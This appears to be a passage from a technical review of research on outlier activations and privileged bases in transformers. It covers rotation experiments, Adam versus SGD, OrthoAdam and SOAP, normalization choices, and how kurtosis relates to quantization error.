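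### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding errors

Elhage and colleagues tested LayerNorm, the easier candidate, by replacing it with an RMSNorm that has one shared gain, so that no operation in the forward pass depended on the coordinate axes. The model performed as well as before, and its activations were about as heavy-tailed, if anything slightly more so. Outliers can therefore arise under Adam without axis-dependent normalization.

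Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that limited numerical precision might make the axes special. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a small value to a large one can round away some or all of the small one. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, 256 + 0.9 gives 256. A network might therefore benefit from storing large features in their own coordinates. Rotating the trained model had barely changed its loss, which is evidence against this idea for the forward pass. But gradients also span many orders of magnitude, so rounding could still have affected the model during training.

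To test this, the team trained two more models with fixed random rotations. When a layer reads from the stream, the model first multiplies the stream vector h by a rotation R, so the layer computes A(Rh) instead of Ah. When a layer writes to the stream, the model applies an inverse rotation, adding Rᵀ(Bz) instead of Bz. Adam trains A and B as usual. The "shared rotation" model uses the same R everywhere, and the "independent rotations" model uses a different one for every read and every write.

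Both models matched the baseline. Their loss curves differed a little early on, and within about a billion tokens the differences were no larger than noise. The kurtosis was another matter:

| Model | Residual stream h | Rotated vector Rh, as it enters a feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no rotation) | far above 3 | same vector |
| Shared rotation | almost exactly 3 | about as heavy-tailed as the baseline |
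| Independent rotations | almost exactly 3 | slightly heavy-tailed, mostly in early layers |

Substituting u = Rh explains the shared-rotation result. Each layer computes Au and, because RRᵀ = I, adds Bz to u. So u obeys the equations of an ordinary residual stream, and Adam updates A and B exactly as it would in an ordinary model. In exact arithmetic, the run is the baseline run in different coordinates. The only difference in practice is that the computer adds and rounds the stream's values in the basis of h. If this rounding caused the outliers, they should have appeared in h, but they appeared in u, the basis of the weights. Elhage and colleagues considered this strong evidence against the rounding hypothesis.

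No single substitution works for the independent-rotations model. Adam still operates along the axes of each weight matrix, but those axes correspond to unrelated directions in the residual stream. Each layer may push activations slightly towards its own axes, but these pushes don't accumulate across layers. The small tails in this model suggest that one layer alone has little effect and that large outliers develop only when many layers share axes.

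Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded that Adam causes the outliers. They had shown that the outliers follow the basis of the weights, and Adam was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depend on that basis. The conclusion was provisional because they had never changed the optimizer. They thought it conceivable that some unidentified mechanism was also at work, and they left further experiments to others.

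### Replacing Adam with SGD

SGD is a natural control because it is rotation equivariant, with or without momentum. In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus compared it with Adam on a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple children's stories in English. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD plus momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This was practical only because the model was so small that training it with Adam took less than 15 minutes on one H100 GPU.

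Kurtosis rises during training with Adam, so an SGD model might have few outliers simply because it is poorly trained. Matching the loss ruled out this explanation.

Caples and Neuhaus write that they "conclusively" show that Adam causes the privileged basis. This is reasonable for their own model, since a difference between 0 and 100 is hard to attribute to chance and the direction agrees with the theory. But one small model and one narrow dataset can't establish that Adam is the only important cause in models with billions of parameters, where massive activations are also much larger. The SGD result should generalize better because, by the symmetry argument, kurtosis should be near 3 at any model size, as long as the normalization gains don't interfere.

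Replacing Adam with SGD also changes several things at once. SGD doesn't divide the gradient by anything, so it lacks Adam's separate divisor for each weight, and its steps shrink when the gradient shrinks, while Adam's mostly do not. The experiment can't show which difference matters. Caples and Neuhaus listed the exact mechanism by which Adam aligns features with the axes as an open question.

In the discussion under their post, a reader asked what would happen if training switched from Adam to SGD partway through. The reply was a guess that the privileged basis would persist. SGD makes features aligned with the axes very unlikely when training starts from random weights, but it has no mechanism that opposes them. The same reasoning would apply to a switch from Adam to any equivariant optimizer.

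The factor of 16 is not fixed. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) relates the gap between Adam and SGD to each optimizer's critical batch size, beyond which larger batches stop helping. Small batches could therefore reduce the compute needed for SGD controls. The paper also reviews evidence that SGD reduces the loss on rare tokens much more slowly than Adam does. Even a comparison at matched loss is therefore not a perfect control, because two models with the same average loss may have learned somewhat different things.

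In October 2024, Kaul and colleagues reported a larger comparison on C4, a dataset of web text. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters on about 5 billion tokens, and ran SGD for eight times as many steps to help it converge. All the models in the table below used a single shared normalization gain and softmax-1, the modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing.

| Optimizer | Training steps | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
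|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | 40,000 | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |

RMSProp keeps Adam's second moments but drops the momentum. The model trained with it had a kurtosis of 70, which suggests that a separate divisor for each parameter is enough to produce outliers. It is hard to say whether momentum makes them worse, because the RMSProp model also had a higher perplexity.

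SGD without momentum finished far behind Adam, so its kurtosis of about 3 is weak evidence by itself. The run with momentum is more informative, because it reached a lower perplexity than Adam with a kurtosis of only 5, compared with Adam's 140. A kurtosis of 5 is still further above 3 than chance would explain, so a weak preference for the axes seems to remain, which the symmetry argument does not account for.

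### OrthoAdam

Kaul and colleagues wanted an optimizer that converges like Adam but leaves activations like those of SGD. OrthoAdam, their solution, draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each parameter tensor (such as a weight matrix) before training and never changes it. With the gradient flattened into a vector g, each step has four parts:

1. Rotate the gradient: g′ = Qg.
2. Update Adam's two running averages, the momentum m and the second moment v, with g′ in place of the original gradient.
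3. Compute Adam's step in the rotated basis: s′ = m/(√v + ε).
4. Rotate the step back and apply it: θ ← θ − ηQᵀs′.

Kaul and colleagues noticed that in models trained with Adam, the largest weights were those attached to the outlier features, such as the weights a layer uses to write to the outlying coordinate. Adam must have given those weights unusually large updates. Under OrthoAdam, a large step along one rotated coordinate spreads over many weights when Qᵀ rotates it back, so it can't build up a single coordinate of the residual stream in the same way.

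OrthoAdam changes the basis without using curvature (how steeply the loss bends in different directions). Shampoo and SOAP derive their bases from past gradients, which carry information about curvature. If outliers disappear under SOAP, the reason might be that its learned basis made optimization more effective. OrthoAdam's matrix Q is random and contains no information about the loss. OrthoAdam also keeps Adam's formula, constants and learning rate, so it is intended to differ from Adam only in the axes along which the divisors act. SGD, by contrast, removes the divisors.

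The separation is imperfect because a random rotation also makes the divisors more alike. Each rotated coordinate mixes many entries of the gradient, so the coordinates tend to have similar average sizes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in a GPT-2 model. After training with a random rotation of all parameters, the second moments were more concentrated than in ordinary Adam. OrthoAdam may therefore reduce outliers partly because it treats weights more equally.

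Giving each weight matrix its own Q also matters. In the independent-rotations model, a reading matrix A has the effective weights AR, so Adam receives a rotated gradient, and multiplying by R rotates its step back. This is OrthoAdam with a rotation only on the residual stream's side of the matrix, so Elhage and colleagues had in effect already run a version of it in 2023. Their shared-rotation model suggests that if every matrix used the same rotated axes, the outliers would reappear along those axes, where a kurtosis computed in the standard basis would miss them.

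### How much of the reduction comes from the optimizer

The best-known result for OrthoAdam is a drop in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token in a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. At the other tokens, kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0. This comparison changes both the optimizer and the softmax, and Kaul and colleagues tested the two changes separately only in smaller models. The table gives mean kurtosis over all layers, and each of these models has a single shared normalization gain.

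| Model and tokens | Adam | Adam + softmax-1 | OrthoAdam | OrthoAdam + softmax-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 60M, first token | 314 | 106 | 261 | 7.6 |
| GPT-2 60M, other tokens | 78 | 81 | 11 | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 130M, first token | 515 | 175 | 446 | 10 |
| GPT-2 130M, other tokens | 142 | 144 | 20 | 7.3 |
| Llama2 130M, first token | 435 | 208 | 436 | 4.2 |
| Llama2 130M, other tokens | 170 | 181 | 170 | 6.9 |

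In the GPT-2 models, OrthoAdam accounts for most of the reduction in kurtosis at ordinary tokens, and adding softmax-1 lowers it a little further. At the first token, OrthoAdam alone lowers the kurtosis by less than a fifth, and only the two changes together nearly eliminate the excess.

The Llama2 model doesn't fit this account. With OrthoAdam alone, all its outlier measures, including the largest activations and those at ordinary tokens, were within 2% of those for Adam, which is surprisingly close for two different optimizers. If the result is correct, attention sinks can sustain outliers throughout the sequence even when Adam's divisors no longer act along the axes. Only the GPT-2 runs therefore support the claim that changing the basis is enough to remove outlier features at ordinary tokens.

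A separate set of shorter runs, which included SGD, shows the same dependence on softmax-1. Replacing softmax-1 with the standard softmax raised OrthoAdam's kurtosis from 3.0 to 323. Each of these runs has only one kurtosis value, and the 323 probably describes mainly the first token. In the longer run with OrthoAdam and the standard softmax, kurtosis was 446 at the first token and 20 elsewhere, which would average only about 22 over all 256 positions.

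Normalization mattered just as much. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam and softmax-1 but restored the usual normalization layers, which have a separate gain for each coordinate, kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 188 with LayerNorm and to 381 with RMSNorm. The corresponding values for Adam were 245 and 230, so with RMSNorm, which most current models use, OrthoAdam was no better than Adam.

Adam can produce outliers in models without separate gains, but in models with them, outliers can also arise when the divisors act in a random basis. *S2D* (2026) cites the earlier SGD and rotation experiments as evidence that extreme magnitudes are preventable artifacts of AdamW. Those experiments show that outliers are preventable in some models, but AdamW is not their only possible cause.

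Separate gains might encourage outliers because a network can then use one large coordinate to rescale the others, as Qiu and colleagues propose. In their tests on models with 2 billion parameters, training diverged when they clipped all values in the stream above 100. They then added learned gates to the attention layers and after each RMSNorm, so that the network could rescale its activations directly. With the same optimizer, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 430 and the loss improved from 1.964 to 1.951. A model may make use of large values however they arise, and a different architecture can make them less necessary.

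Activations can also be large when kurtosis is near 3. In the GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 together gave a kurtosis of 3.1, yet the largest activation at ordinary tokens averaged 333. The largest of many Gaussian values is only a few times the typical one, so typical coordinates must have been around 50 to 100. With 1,024 coordinates, the vector would have had a length of roughly 1,600 to 3,200, compared with an average of 3,801 for the largest single coordinate under Adam. Much of the large component may therefore have survived in a direction spread across many coordinates, where it does not count as an outlier.

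Spreading out a large component can help quantization as much as removing it. In the 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, storing the weights in 4 bits raised perplexity from 13.4 to 3,578 with Adam and the standard softmax, but only from 13.3 to 13.6 with both changes. Llama2 again behaved differently. When trained with Adam, it had a kurtosis similar to that of the GPT-2 model of the same size, but 4-bit weights raised its perplexity only from 17.4 to 21.5, while GPT-2's rose from 22.9 to 680.

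### How the first token's vector grows

The rotation experiments concern the direction of a large activation, while *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) studies its size, using a toy task with text-like sequences of characters. Each sequence begins with a start token. Usually the next character is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. But when the current character is one of three common ones ("t", "e" or the space), the next character is a copy of the one before it. An attention head is useful for this copying but isn't needed at other positions, so there it attends mostly to the start token, which becomes an attention sink.

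On this task, transformers with three layers developed unusually long stream vectors, but those with one or two layers did not. Under Adam, the length of the start token's vector after the first layer increased linearly with the number of training steps. Under SGD, the attention sink remained but the long vector disappeared. The long vector also disappeared when Guo and colleagues replaced softmax attention with ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1.

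They found the same linear growth in OLMo-7B, a language model with public checkpoints from throughout its training. In layer 24, the length of the first token's vector was still growing after about 449,000 steps, long after attention to the sink tokens had levelled off. This agrees with the toy result, but it doesn't show that Adam causes the growth, because there is no version of OLMo-7B trained with SGD for comparison.

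Adam's update rule may explain the growth. Normalization removes a vector's length, so as the vector grows, lengthening it further changes the next layer's input less, and the gradient shrinks. SGD's steps shrink with the gradient, while Adam's can stay about the same size as long as the gradient keeps its sign. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the attention scores in a one-layer model grew roughly logarithmically for much of training under the same optimizer. Guo and colleagues' theorems about the attention sinks do not cover the linear growth.

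A vector's length is the same in every basis, so these results can't show whether the peak lies on a coordinate axis. They do suggest that Adam has two separable effects: its steps stay large when gradients become small, and it rescales each coordinate separately. An optimizer with only the first property might produce equally long vectors in directions that aren't along the axes. Muon is one such optimizer, and it too can leave attention sinks in place without outliers. SGD lacks both properties, so the SGD experiments can't separate their effects.

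### What a rotation costs

Elhage et al. and Kaul et al. both reported that their rotated models performed as well as ordinary ones, but research on optimization seems to contradict them. In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) applied a random rotation to all the parameters of a GPT-2 model at once and found that Adam trained much more slowly. In the rotated basis, Adam was even slower than AdaSGD, which divides the whole update by one shared number instead of using a separate divisor for each parameter.

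Zhang and colleagues investigated which rotations do the damage. Their procedure is the same as OrthoAdam's: rotate the gradient, apply Adam and rotate the step back. As a check, they ran SGD with a rotation of all parameters, which made no difference. They then tried Adam with rotations that mixed different sets of weights, in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters:

| Rotation | Weights it mixes | Effect on training GPT-2 |
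|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | those leading into the same output unit | none, or a slight improvement |
| Input-wise | those coming from the same input unit | some slowdown |
| Layer-wise | all weights in one matrix | greater slowdown |
| Global | all weights in the model | 16% slowdown |

The global rotation slowed a vision transformer by 96% but had little effect on ResNet-50, an image classifier without attention layers.

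The experiments mixed different weights, which explains much of the contradiction. In the shared-rotation model, Adam updates the same weights in the same basis as in the baseline, so we have no reason to expect worse performance. The independent-rotations model mixes coordinates only on the stream's side of each matrix. For a reading matrix this is an output-wise rotation, which Zhang and colleagues found harmless. For a writing matrix it is an input-wise rotation, which hurts performance somewhat. Unlike a global rotation, neither model mixes weights from different layers. Such mixing isn't part of the residual stream's symmetry, and removing the outliers doesn't require it.

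Results for the embedding matrix support this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues rotated one type of matrix at a time, performance fell most when they mixed all the weights of the embedding matrix. Mixing only the weights within each token caused no noticeable loss. They suspect this is because of token frequency. Rare tokens produce gradients much less often than common ones, and Adam's separate divisors can compensate for this, but not if a rotation mixes rare and common tokens. A rotation of the residual stream doesn't mix weights from different tokens.

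OrthoAdam is harder to classify. Its published algorithm uses one rotation for each parameter tensor, which would make it layer-wise. But for a single 768 × 3,072 weight matrix, that rotation would be a matrix with about 5.6 trillion entries, so a practical implementation has to use a rotation that needs less memory and compute. How much the rotation hurts training should then depend on which weights it mixes.

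OrthoAdam seems to raise perplexity slightly. Among models that all use softmax-1, its perplexity is higher than Adam's in every available pair: 31.8 against 31.6, 22.8 against 22.7, 17.3 against 17.2, and 26.8 against 26.6. Kaul and colleagues report no loss of performance, but they compare a model that has both OrthoAdam and softmax-1 with one that has neither, and softmax-1 alone lowers perplexity by 0.2 or 0.3.

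The reports of "no loss" and of a 16% slowdown seem largely compatible, because a slowdown of that size would change perplexity only slightly. With Adam and softmax-1, the 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model reached a perplexity of 26.6 in 40,000 steps and 22.7 in 320,000. At that rate, training for 16% more steps would lower perplexity by only about 1%. OrthoAdam's perplexity is 0.4 to 0.8% higher than Adam's, which would correspond to a slowdown of roughly 6 to 10%. This estimate is crude, because the perplexities have only one decimal place and the training schedules differ.

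A well-chosen rotation can even speed Adam up. When Zhang and colleagues ran Adam in the basis of each layer's gradient singular vectors, recomputed every 250 steps, GPT-2 trained faster than with ordinary Adam. SOAP's learned rotations work similarly. Across the rotations they tested, training was faster when the singular values of Adam's updates were closer to equal, and Muon makes them equal by design. Zhang and colleagues measured training speed but not outliers, so their results do not show whether a rotation that speeds up Adam also lowers kurtosis.

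## Shampoo and SOAP in models of about 130 million parameters

In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), He, Noci and colleagues found that SOAP's learned rotations lower kurtosis as well as speeding up training. Their experiments are small, but they compare the same update rule in two bases. They also vary the architecture, the learning rate and Adam's constant ε, all of which matter. They use neuron-RMS kurtosis, which is between 1 and about 3 in a model without special axes.

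### AdamW and AdaFactor in two bases

He et al. compared AdamW with SOAP, which is AdamW in the eigenbasis of Shampoo's matrices L and R. They also compared AdaFactor with AdaFactor in that eigenbasis, which is close to Shampoo with exponent −1/2. The optimizers in each pair differ mainly in the axes along which their divisors act.

The models had 130 million parameters, six layers and a residual stream of 768 coordinates. They learned to predict the next token in CodeParrot, a dataset of Python code. They used SRMSNorm, a version of RMSNorm without learned gains, so rotating the stream leaves the loss unchanged. The initial weights were Gaussian, as the symmetry argument requires. He and colleagues also capped the gradient's overall length, which doesn't favour any axis.

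Kurtosis rose much higher with AdamW and AdaFactor than with their rotated versions, and the choice between AdamW and AdaFactor made little difference. Both rotated optimizers lowered the loss faster per step than the unrotated ones, so undertraining can't explain the result. The SOAP runs used different averaging constants from the usual AdamW ones (β₁ = β₂ = 0.95 instead of 0.9 and 0.999). But in a later experiment with no momentum and β₂ = 0.95 for both optimizers, AdamW still produced outliers and SOAP reduced them.

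These runs used large batches of 4,096 sequences and kept the learning rate at its maximum of 0.001 for most of training, which tends to increase kurtosis under AdamW. He and colleagues therefore repeated both comparisons with a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate declines gradually, and with several batch sizes. Each run used a billion tokens, so smaller batches meant more steps. The rotated optimizer produced lower kurtosis in every case.

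The rotated AdaFactor left the vocabulary side of the embedding matrix, which has 50,000 entries, unrotated. The outliers did not return, which fits the earlier argument that working along token axes does not single out coordinates of the stream. But the result may not carry over to Shampoo itself, since Vlassis and colleagues later found that Shampoo had the highest MMR of six optimizers.

In an image-classification experiment, He and colleagues compared Adam with SGD, which has no divisors. They trained a six-layer network without attention on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, where SGD converges about as fast as Adam. Kurtosis peaked at around 40 in individual layers under Adam, so outliers are not specific to transformers. Under SGD, kurtosis was lower and fell during training. Outliers are not inevitable under Adam, however. In a vision transformer with 86 million parameters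 trained with AdamW, average kurtosis peaked at about 20 and then dropped sharply, unlike in comparable language models.

### Learning rate and epsilon

Lowering AdamW's learning rate also reduces outliers. In the 130-million-parameter models, cutting the maximum learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 lowered kurtosis without slowing convergence. Cutting it from 0.001 to 0.0006 had the same effect in a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

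The constant ε affects how strongly Adam adapts to each weight. Adam divides the momentum by √S + ε, so ε hardly matters for weights whose typical gradient √S is much larger than ε. When √S is much smaller, the divisor is roughly ε for every weight, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. For example, if two weights have √S values of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, then with ε = 10⁻⁸ Adam multiplies the first weight's momentum by a factor about 99 times larger than the second's. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the factor is only about twice as large.

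In the 130-million-parameter models, raising ε from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ steadily lowered the kurtosis averaged over three seeds. Changing ε below 10⁻⁶ made little difference, and the models converged about equally fast at all values under 3 × 10⁻⁴. In a model with 7 billion parameters, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but significantly slowed training.

He and colleagues conclude that adaptivity plays a crucial role in outliers. The ε experiments are weaker evidence for this than the rotation experiments, because a larger ε also makes the steps smaller. In the example above, the larger ε divides the first weight's steps by 100 and the second's by 2. Some of the reduction in kurtosis could therefore come from a lower effective learning rate. SOAP avoids this problem because it reduced kurtosis at the same nominal learning rate and with the usual small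 ε.

### The Outlier Protected block

Most transformers normalize the residual stream each time a layer reads from it, an arrangement called Pre-Norm, or Pre-LN if the normalization is LayerNorm. He and colleagues first tested whether the normalization's learned gains cause outliers. Under AdamW, kurtosis peaked at more than 10,000 times its initial value with LayerNorm, RMSNorm and SRMSNorm, and it was highest with SRMSNorm, which has no gains. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that outliers do not require separate gains.

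Removing the normalization layers had a much larger effect, but a transformer without them usually trains poorly. He and colleagues compensated for their absence in what they call the Outlier Protected block:

Y = X + β·Attention(X)

X_new = Y + β·FeedForward(αY)

The factor β is below 1 and shrinks with the square root of the number of layers, so that each layer changes the stream only slightly. The optional factor α keeps the feed-forward inputs at a suitable size. Inside the attention layer, the block normalizes the queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine how much tokens attend to one another. This prevents "entropy collapse", in which each token attends to just one position and training becomes unstable.

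The block trained about as well as Pre-LN. Perplexity was 18.9 against 19.1 at 100 million parameters, 16.2 for both at 320 million, and 14.6 against 14.9 at 1.2 billion. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis was at times up to 10,000 times lower than with Pre-LN, although it slowly rose to around 20. The advantage persisted when He and colleagues trained models of that size on 90 billion tokens. With 7 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked below 10, compared with over 600 for Pre-Norm.

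In models of 130 million parameters with ordinary RMSNorm, peak kurtosis at the input to the second layer averaged 132 over three seeds. Scaling down each layer's contribution lowered the peak to 46, and normalizing the queries and keys as well lowered it to 13. With the full Outlier Protected block, it was 4.3. All these models used AdamW, so per-coordinate updates do not by themselves produce extreme outliers.

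### Quantizing OPT-125m

He and colleagues then tested combinations of the architectures and optimizers on OPT-125m, a language model with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. They trained each version on about 12 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia, then quantized its weights and activations to 8-bit integers. The third architecture, Gated Attention, is an earlier Pre-Norm design that makes it easier for an attention head to add nothing to the residual stream.

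Each AdamW setting in the table adds a change to the one before it. The second removes dropout (the random switching-off of units during training), the third raises the maximum learning rate from 0.0004 to 0.001, and the fourth raises ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. SOAP uses the higher learning rate and the smaller ε, so the third row is its closest comparison. Each cell gives the average kurtosis over layers, followed by perplexity before and after quantization.

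| Setting | Pre-LN | Gated Attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, default | 25.6; 16.00 → 63.4 | 4.5; 15.63 → 16.2 | 3.6; 15.64 → 16.01 |
| AdamW, no dropout | 46.7; 15.53 → 105.9 | 28.8; 15.08 → 18.7 | 7.1; 15.15 → 15.78 |
| AdamW, higher learning rate | 61.4; 15.40 → 59.0 | 28.8; 14.99 → 17.04 | 12.0; 14.96 → 15.60 |
| AdamW, larger ε | 43.6; 15.19 → 216.2 | 16.0; 14.78 → 15.54 | 6.0; 14.89 → 15.62 |
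| SOAP | 5.1; 14.80 → 16.43 | 16.7; 14.65 → 15.64 | 1.2; 14.71 → 14.87 |

With Pre-LN, SOAP cut kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and produced the only model that remained usable after quantization. SOAP also had the lowest perplexity before quantization in all three architectures. The best quantized model combined SOAP with the Outlier Protected block, and quantization raised its perplexity by only 0.16.

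A kurtosis of 5.1 is a large improvement, but the model still has outliers, because a model without special axes would score at most about 3. If a single coordinate were responsible, it would be about 8 times as large as each of the other 767 at a kurtosis of 5.1, and about 17 times as large at 61.4. SOAP with the Outlier Protected block scores 1.2, as expected for a model without special axes. Pre-LN's learned gains and mean subtraction may explain part of the difference between 5.1 and 1.2, since they favour particular directions whatever the optimizer.

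SOAP helped least with Gated Attention. It lowered kurtosis from 28.8 to 16.7, while AdamW with a larger ε reached 16.0 and quantized slightly better. With the default settings, AdamW had a kurtosis of only 4.5, lower than SOAP's in either Pre-Norm design. The optimizer's effect thus depends heavily on the attention mechanism, as it did for OrthoAdam. Kaul and colleagues found that OrthoAdam helped little once they restored LayerNorm with separate gains. SOAP, however, greatly lowered kurtosis in a model with ordinary LayerNorm. The two groups used different kurtosis measures and training data, so it is unclear whether SOAP's learned basis explains the difference.

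He et al. describe kurtosis as highly correlated with quantization error. The correlation is clear between the best and worst models but does not hold in closer comparisons. Raising ε in the Pre-LN model lowered its kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6 but raised its quantized perplexity from 59 to 216. With SOAP, quantization raised perplexity by 1.63 in the Pre-LN model and by only 0.99 in the Gated Attention model, which had three times the kurtosis. The quantized perplexities of the Pre-LN models trained with AdamW are also very noisy, with standard deviations between 11 and 88 over three quantization runs.

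### Correlated inputs and correlated coordinates

He and colleagues derived an identity that helps explain where the outliers go. Let X be a matrix of activations with n rows, one for each input, and d columns, one for each coordinate. Scale it so that its entries have a mean square of 1, which does not affect kurtosis. Then define two matrices of dot products:

F = XᵀX and C = XXᵀ

F is a d × d matrix that measures how pairs of coordinates vary together. C is an n × n matrix that measures how similar pairs of inputs are. The trace of a product stays the same if we move its first factor to the end, so

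tr(F²) = tr(XᵀXXᵀX) = tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) = tr(C²)

Both matrices are symmetric, so each of these traces equals the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The j-th diagonal entry of F is nsⱼ², where sⱼ is the root-mean-square size of coordinate j. Because the mean of sⱼ² is 1, the squares of the diagonal entries add up to n²d times the kurtosis. Separating them from the other entries gives

n²d · kurtosis + Σ Fᵢⱼ² (over i ≠ j) = Σ C_αβ² (over all α, β)

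The right-hand side grows as inputs become more alike. If it is large, either the kurtosis must be large or different coordinates must be strongly correlated, or both.

Two identical inputs with two coordinates each show the trade-off. If both inputs are (√2, 0), the kurtosis is 2 and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the left-hand side is 8 × 2 + 0 = 16. Rotating both inputs by 45 degrees turns them into (1, 1). The kurtosis drops to 1, but the off-diagonal entries of F are now both 2, so the left-hand side is still 8 × 1 + 8 = 16. A rotation never changes C, so it can only move the total between kurtosis and correlations among coordinates.

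In models trained with AdamW, kurtosis makes up much of the total. He and colleagues found that the layers with the highest kurtosis in the 1.2-billion-parameter Pre-LN model also had the most similar inputs, and that kurtosis and input similarity rose and fell together during training. In the worst layer, the average correlation between inputs peaked above 0.8 and kurtosis peaked above 1,000. With 2,048 coordinates, a correlation of 0.8 makes the right-hand side, divided by n²d, at least 0.8² × 2,048 ≈ 1,300. If the peaks coincided, kurtosis could account for most of this, and the component shared by all inputs would then lie almost entirely on one or a few coordinates. Scaling down each layer's contribution made the inputs less alike and lowered peak kurtosis about tenfold.

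This link did not hold for SOAP and the rotated AdaFactor. In the 130-million-parameter comparison, inputs under these two optimizers were more correlated than under the ordinary optimizers, yet their kurtosis was lower. Correlations between different coordinates made up nearly all of the total. The inputs still shared a large component, but it was spread over many coordinates, as the large component under OrthoAdam seemed to be.

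The identity does not determine how the total divides, and He and colleagues think current theory cannot predict it. The symmetry argument partly explains the division. An equivariant optimizer does not favor the axes over other directions when it places the shared component, and a shared component in a random direction raises kurtosis to at most about 3, however similar the inputs are. Adam can place the component on an axis, but neither the identity nor the symmetry argument shows why it does.

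### How a training step changes kurtosis

In an appendix, He and colleagues break down the growth of kurtosis by powers of the learning rate. Consider one coordinate, whose value x changes by δ in a training step. Write p for the mean of x² over inputs, a for the mean of xδ and b for the mean of δ². The step changes p to p + 2a + b. Kurtosis depends on the average of p² over coordinates, and p² becomes

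p² + 4pa + (4a² + 2pb) + 4ab + b²

Since δ is roughly proportional to the learning rate, the term 4pa is linear in the learning rate and 4a² + 2pb is quadratic. The linear term can have either sign, but the quadratic term is never negative, so it accumulates even when successive steps point in random directions. It is also largest for coordinates that are already large.

To separate the effects of individual steps, He and colleagues trained 130-million-parameter models without momentum. In the Pre-LN model, the quadratic term accounted for most of the growth in the fourth moment. SOAP, a lower learning rate and a larger ε all reduced this term, which may explain why all three reduce outliers. In the Outlier Protected block, the quadratic term was also large, but a negative linear term and a growing second moment offset it.

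With ordinary momentum, however, the linear term dominated the Pre-LN model's growth. One likely reason is that momentum makes successive steps point in similar directions. If a coordinate grows from 0 to 1 in k equal steps, for example, the quadratic terms contribute only 1/k of the increase in its square. The breakdown therefore describes training without momentum well, but it doesn't establish that the quadratic term drives outliers in normal training.

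### Pre-Norm and per-coordinate updates

He and colleagues attribute the extreme outliers in large language models to an interaction between Pre-Norm layers and per-coordinate adaptive optimizers. The OPT-125m results at the higher learning rate support the claim that both matter:

| Architecture | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Outlier Protected | 12.0 | 1.2 |

Kurtosis is very high only when Pre-LN is combined with AdamW, which could mean that both are needed. But SOAP reduces kurtosis by similar factors with Pre-LN (about 12) and the Outlier Protected block (10), so Pre-LN and AdamW could also raise kurtosis independently, with their effects multiplying. Gated Attention is harder to reconcile with either explanation, because it also uses Pre-Norm, yet SOAP reduced its kurtosis by a factor of less than 2.

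The largest models in which He and colleagues tested SOAP had about 130 million parameters. Their runs with 1.2 and 7 billion parameters used only AdamW, so those runs show that the architecture matters at those sizes but provide no evidence about SOAP. He and colleagues left larger tests of non-diagonal optimizers to future work. Khona and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with SOAP, which suggests that such tests are now feasible.

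### SOAP in image compression

In *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (January 2026), Zhang and Zhu extended the comparison to neural networks that compress images. In these networks, an encoder turns the image into numbers called latents, which the system rounds and stores in as few bits as possible, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. They trained four such models with Adam and with SOAP, using the same initial learning rate. SOAP reached Adam's final loss in 25 to 35% of the steps. After full training, the SOAP models needed 2 to 4% fewer bits for the same image quality.

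They measured neuron-RMS kurtosis in the latents and in the encoder's fourth layer, which they chose at random. They also quantized weights and activations to 8 bits and measured how many more bits the compressed images then needed for the same quality.

| Model | Latent kurtosis, Adam → SOAP | Fourth-layer kurtosis, Adam → SOAP | Extra bits after quantization, Adam → SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIC | 151.8 → 128.9 | 65.0 → 4.3 | 7.7% → 6.0% |
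| TCM | 128.0 → 93.1 | 12.3 → 1.1 | 7.8% → 5.7% |
| LALIC | 142.3 → 80.8 | 108.5 → 32.3 | 8.1% → 6.0% |
| DCAE | 133.3 → 101.9 | 23.0 → 1.6 | 9.0% → 7.0% |

SOAP reduced kurtosis in the fourth layer of every model, although it was still 32 in LALIC. The latents kept large outliers, with kurtosis between 81 and 129. The system rounds each latent value separately, so their axes are special by design and rotating the latents would change the result. The symmetry argument therefore gives no reason to expect SOAP to remove these outliers. MMR in the latents did fall by about half in ELIC, TCM and DCAE, and by almost 80% in LALIC.

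Zhang and Zhu also present a bound on the growth of kurtosis. They consider a single layer X = HW, treat its input H as fixed during a step, and write SOAP's update as ΔW = −ηPG, where P stands for the combined rotation and rescaling of the gradient G. The quadratic part of the growth in the fourth moment is then at most

c · nd · η² · ‖H‖² · ‖P‖² · ‖G‖²

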